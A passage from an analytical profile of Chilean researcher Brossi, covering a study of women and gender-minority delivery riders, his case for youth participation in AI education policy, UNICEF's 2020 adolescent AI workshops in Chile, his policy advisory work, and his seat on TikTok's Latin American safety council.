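*Resistencias sobre ruedas. Experiencias de mujeres y disidencias en apps de reparto*, by Cortez Oviedo, Ibáñez Canelo and colleagues including Brossi and Castillo, studied women and sexual and gender minorities who worked for delivery apps such as Rappi, Uber Eats and Pedidos Ya in Santiago and the Argentine city of Córdoba in 2020 and 2021. The team followed riders' Facebook and WhatsApp groups, held four online focus groups of five or six people, and accompanied riders on their rounds by day and night. Riders described robbery, dangerous traffic and harassment, some of it from male colleagues. Women in Córdoba said that a puncture or an illness lowered their ranking in the app, and one felt that the companies treated her as a machine. A non-binary rider there lost working time by logging out and cycling back to the centre when orders led too far into districts that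 felt unsafe. Migrant women in Santiago said that people treated them as a source of crime or infection. Some Córdoba riders left the apps and found customers through feminist Facebook groups, where they could plan their trips and keep all their earnings, while the migrant women in Santiago relied more on friends from the job. The results are preliminary, and the team did not design the study to compare the two cities. The young Chileans in GenZAI, who were imagining how machines might change work, barely raised the problem these riders faced, which was that the software kept them in work but penalised them for ordinary human needs.

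## His case for youth participation in AI policy, and his advisory work

In *Student-centred requirements for the ethics of AI in education*, Brossi, Castillo and Cortesi (2022) argued that students should have a say in these systems at every stage, from design and development to regulation and use in schools. Pupils can't easily leave a school that uses AI to mark their work.

The chapter draws on the Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education, a set of international recommendations from 2019. Brossi and colleagues considered youth participation critical to most of an education ministry's work, including planning policy, managing schools, supporting teachers and assessing pupils. They argued that adult-centric views of AI may keep young people out of decisions that matter for their future. They also wanted adults to recognise young people's multiple identities and voices.

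This is partly an argument about fairness. If a school uses an algorithm to judge students, those students have an interest in how it works, whether or not their advice would improve it. The argument is also practical, because students know things about their own lives that adults miss, as the Hablatam workshops showed.

The practical argument is weaker when students know little about the technology. They may still know what they want from a school, but they can't judge a particular system until someone explains it to them, and whoever explains it can influence their answer.

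The chapter's advice on method comes from student-centred design and research in Latin America. By 2022 Brossi had done such work, including Hablatam and workshops in Chile for UNICEF, which are a good test of what the approach can achieve.

### The workshops in Chile

UNICEF's *Adolescent Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports on workshops held to inform its guidance for governments and companies on AI and children. The workshops involved 245 people aged 12 to 19 in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. In the acknowledgements, UNICEF thanks Brossi, as director of the university's "Artificial Intelligence & Society Hub", and UNICEF Chile for helping to recruit participants and run the workshops. The method was UNICEF's own, developed by Katarzyna Pawelczyk with María José Ravalli, who had written the foreword to Brossi's 2018 book.

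Of the 245 participants, 153 were from Chile, largely because of the pandemic. The other countries held face-to-face workshops with between 9 and 26 people each, while the Chilean team had to use Zoom and met for two hours a day from 20 to 23 July 2020. Participants were 13 to 17 years old and came from 16 regions. 58% were girls and 38% were boys.

The facilitators trained beforehand in ethics, safety and crisis management. They used polls, a survey and video stories, and divided participants into small groups to discuss case studies. Across the five countries, the cases included face recognition for school security, software that selects university applicants, and a home assistant that might have a duty to report bullying. Each group considered the benefits, the risks and who was responsible.

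Facilitators thought the cases made an abstract subject concrete and that polls and written answers helped shy participants contribute. In Chile, many adolescents also liked having an AI expert there to explain difficult points. These techniques are sensible, but adults still chose the cases and so decided much of what the groups discussed. A more open question about how to make AI better for adolescents partly made up for this.

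Most of the Chileans agreed that AI needs a lot of data, and a few knew of exceptions such as small neural networks. Some were willing to give a system their own data to improve its results. Every session had a lively debate about whether AI has a conscience, and most participants thought it could not have one yet but might in future. They worried that algorithms would reinforce inequalities of gender, race and class, and wanted citizens to hold designers to account.

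Some also felt that adults consulted them but did not treat them as decision-makers. One participant said the digital world had a clear "adult-centric bias" because mostly adults had created it. Brossi makes the same argument in almost the same words. The participant may have picked up the term from a facilitator, though a politically active teenager in Chile could easily have known it already.

These young people seem to have known more about AI than those in the later GenZAI interviews, most of whom said they knew little. A few in the earlier group had designed AI applications at school. The most likely reason is that teenagers who sign up for eight hours of online discussion about AI are already interested in it.

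They also needed a connection good enough for Zoom. UNICEF presented the online format as a success because it reached more people in more places. The format did widen geographic reach, but UNICEF gave no breakdown by income, and in the same year teachers told the Hablatam team about pupils who could not get online for their lessons.

AI can affect children who never use it, and they may be the hardest to consult. Chile's Sistema Alerta Niñez is a state system that estimates the risk that a child's rights will be violated. The government developed it as a pilot for local children's offices, according to *IA e inclusión*, a case study by the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales. Children whom such a system flags would have a lot to say about it, but they are probably less likely than most to join an online workshop.

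### What reached UNICEF's guidance

UNICEF published its draft *Policy guidance on AI for children* in September 2020, about two months after the Chilean workshops. The draft sets nine requirements for AI that affects children, on subjects such as privacy, safety, fairness and inclusion.

The chapter on these requirements opens with a quotation from a participant in Chile, who wanted schools to teach AI because people use it all the time and have "no idea" about it. One requirement is to prepare children for present and future developments in AI. Another is to encourage their active participation in designing, developing and using AI systems, which is close to what Brossi, Castillo and Cortesi argued two years later.

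The project's funder, the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, also reported a Chilean participant's idea. Its *UNICEF gathered young persons’ perspectives on artificial intelligence* quotes the adolescent, who suggested talks in schools or advertising so that understanding AI would become as common as understanding electricity.

Showing that the workshops caused any of the requirements is much harder. UNICEF also consulted more than 200 experts and officials from 39 countries, received 33 survey responses from others, and used existing research, including a Berkman Klein Center report on youth and AI. Many of these people would have recommended AI education without the workshops. The draft's summary mostly combines children's views from different countries, so a reader can't tell which points came from Chile.

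Sandra Cortesi, the third author of the 2022 chapter, was on the project's expert advisory board and could influence the text more directly than Brossi or the teenagers could. The draft's acknowledgements name Cortesi but not Brossi, and mention the workshop organisers only as a group. UNICEF probably got good quotations from the workshops and more confidence in ideas that its experts already had. A clause that changed after the Chilean sessions would be better evidence that the workshops influenced the text.

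Even a clause like that would have been only a recommendation. UNICEF, which the Chilean teenagers were advising, had reviewed 19 national AI strategies and found that they paid little attention to children, but it could not make governments or companies do better.

UNICEF could have made the consultation stronger by publishing which proposals it accepted or rejected, and why, especially where participants disagreed. Across the workshops, some wanted parents to control how children use AI, while others thought this could invade children's privacy. Someone still has to choose between these views after listening to young people.

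UNICEF's *AI for children* describes how governments and companies later tried out the draft guidance, which led to eight case studies and a global forum in late 2021. The third version appeared in December 2025. According to XUNICEF News and Views' *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025), it drew on a twelve-country study with children and caregivers and added subjects such as AI companions and AI-generated sexual abuse material.

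Consultation has also grown. UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* draws on focus groups and a survey of nearly 54,000 children and young people in 184 countries. The survey reached far more people than the Chilean workshops, but a questionnaire gives respondents little chance to hear an explanation, argue and change their minds.

### Advice to governments and international bodies

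IA+SIC reported several policy activities after its first year, including the UNICEF workshops. Information about the others comes from the group's own statement, the Universidad de Chile's *Núcleo Inteligencia Artificial y Sociedad [IA+SIC]*.

| Body or policy | What IA+SIC reported doing |
|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency | Took part in recommendations to policymakers on protecting children online |
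| AI policies of Colombia and Peru | Took part in working groups |
| Chile's national AI strategy | Collaborated in efforts to develop it |
| Chilean Senate's commission on the future | Belonged to a subcommittee on regulating cybersecurity and digital platforms |
| Chile's Consejo para la Transparencia (Transparency Council) | Joined a working group on a national strategy against disinformation in 2020, and coordinated its sub-group on training and public outreach |

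This is a lot for a group that was about a year old, but the group describes most of it in modest terms, such as taking part in a working group, which can mean drafting a chapter or attending two meetings. IA+SIC's clearest responsibility was at the Transparency Council, where it coordinated the people who were to design and carry out a training plan in 2021. The group wrote its statement before that work was due, so the statement doesn't cover the results.

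The entry on Chile's strategy is ambiguous, since it could refer to the government's AI policy or to the strategy from Senator Girardi's commission.

UNICEF's acknowledgements independently confirm Brossi's part in the Chilean workshops. His Berkman Klein Center profile also mentions advice to the ITU, and adds UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. He probably supplied this information himself, so it is only weak confirmation. The group is the only source for the roles in Colombia, Peru, the Senate and the Transparency Council. There is no particular reason to doubt its account, but the account doesn't show that Brossi or IA+SIC changed any of the policies.

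Chile published its first national AI policy in 2021. According to Acevedo (2024), a software executive, the science ministry presented an updated version in 2024, with an action plan and a bill, after UNESCO assessed the country's readiness for AI. UNESCO had consulted more than 300 people in Chile, including AI experts, civil society representatives and members of the public, so it would be difficult to identify any one participant's effect.

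The bill sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, with a technical council to define them and a future data protection agency to impose penalties, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024). It also provides for controlled testing and help for smaller companies. Congress merged it with an earlier bill but had not passed the combined bill by December 2025, when Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara criticised tensions and limitations in its design in *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025). Its progress since then is unclear.

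### Bias, literacy and regulation

Brossi's public positions since 2023 are broader than any of these policies. The main source for them is his interview with El Mercurio, in which he said that bias in AI comes from its data and from a narrow group of designers from industrialised countries.

More recent research supports him on geography. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, found that AI companies, talent and computing power remain concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States. But the industry is not only Western, since China holds 69.7% of AI patents, compared with 14.2% for the United States. Patents are a rough guide to who designs the systems people use, but China's role is large enough that Brossi's description of designers as white men is too simple.

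His point about data is stronger. Okolo and Raji argue that countries outside the West often have to use systems trained on Western data, which may not suit local conditions. A Chilean company that builds a product on such a system has the same problem, however representative its team is. More varied teams might notice bias sooner, but they can't fix it if they have no control over the data.

Most participants in the UNICEF workshops had learned about AI at home or from friends and said it was not part of their lessons, which supports Brossi's complaint that schools are behind on critical digital literacy. The teenagers in Chile who had built AI applications at school were among the exceptions.

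However, a pupil who understands how an admissions algorithm works may still have no way to appeal its decision. Critical literacy would help young people take part in decisions about AI, as the 2022 chapter proposed, but only if someone gives them the chance.

The home assistant from the UNICEF case studies is a good example of why Brossi wanted social scientists to help design AI. Engineers can measure how often it recognises bullying correctly, but they are less able to judge whether a child would trust a device that might report a private conversation, or whom it should tell if the bully is a brother. Social research could answer some of these questions before the product went on sale. The company might not delay a launch because of the findings, however, and Brossi did not say what power the researchers should have.

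He has been less specific about regulation. He called for human auditing of chatbots and for AI that respects human rights, but either could be a legal duty or a voluntary practice. Participants in a session at the LACIGF, a regional internet governance forum, more directly considered regulation necessary to guarantee rights and prevent wider inequality. They wanted women, young people, and rural and indigenous communities to have a place in it.

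The most recent public text with Brossi's name on it is the March 2026 open letter from the Comunidad Académica Interdisciplinaria, Universidad de Chile. Its signatories wrote that AI was changing how people produce, share and validate knowledge, but their demands concerned the university. Brossi is not known to have taken a public position on Chile's AI bill or on the risks of more advanced AI.

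### TikTok's safety council

Brossi told El Mercurio that he advised companies as well as governments. His Berkman Klein Center profile lists one of them, TikTok, where he sits on the External Safety Advisory Council for Latin America. The profile doesn't include his start date or whether TikTok pays him.

TikTok has set up such councils since 2020. By August 2024 it had nine regional councils and a separate one on content in the United States, according to TikTok (2024). Members are outside experts in subjects such as youth safety, free expression and hate speech who advise the company on its policies and product features. De Bailliencourt (2021), then a TikTok policy manager, said at the launch that the European members come from universities and civil society.

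Brazil has its own TikTok safety advisory council. BrazilJS's *TikTok apresenta Conselho Consultivo de Segurança do Brasil* reported that members would meet TikTok's regional managers every three months to discuss matters such as child safety, digital literacy and mental health, and would prepare a report with their observations. The Latin American council may work in much the same way.

It is unclear how much power the councils have. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, noted in *External Advisory Council Engagement* (2026) that TikTok's community guidelines mentioned the councils without explaining their mandate or authority. The service later logged the removal of that mention on 14 July 2026, but the same record shows no changes to the clause. Even if TikTok removed the mention, the councils may well have continued.

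Academics have good reason to accept these seats. TikTok is one of the main platforms for children in Latin America, and it can change a harmful feature much faster than a parliament can pass a law. Someone who has spent years listening to teenagers in the region may notice problems that managers elsewhere would miss. Brossi and Dodds argued in 2019 that private infrastructure shapes young people's social lives, and an adviser has at least some access to the people who run it.

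The main objection is that TikTok benefits from the council even if it ignores the advice. TikTok told California's attorney general that it consults its regional councils about its policies. In material for Singapore's media regulator, TikTok described the members of its regional council there as independent safety experts. A respected scholar's name can therefore help a company in its dealings with regulators, while the public cannot check what the scholar recommended or what the company did about it.

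The role can also conflict with research. Brossi studies young people's use of platforms, and his profile lists platform governance among his subjects. An adviser may hesitate to criticise a company that provides access, or may learn things in meetings that they can't publish. University researchers without such a role can be blunter. In April 2025, El Colegio de México's *Reclutamiento criminal en TikTok* (2025) reported preliminary findings on more than 100 active accounts linked to criminal recruitment, arms sales, human trafficking and similar activity. An adviser might have got those accounts closed sooner, but parents and the government might never have heard about them.

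None of this is evidence that the seat has affected Brossi's work. The conflict would be easier to judge if TikTok published the council's terms, any payments and its replies to the members' advice, and if Brossi declared the role whenever he wrote about the platform.

His own argument implies that adult experts can't speak for young users. TikTok has a separate Global Youth Council to represent them, with 15 members aged 15 to 18, according to Ciudad's *TikTok lanza el Consejo Juvenil global* (2024). Other young people have pressed the company from outside. In November 2025, four young activists, one of them from Argentina, were due to take a petition with 170,260 signatures to TikTok's Dublin office, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Más de 170.000 personas respaldan petición global* (2025). They wanted TikTok to change a design they called toxic and addictive.
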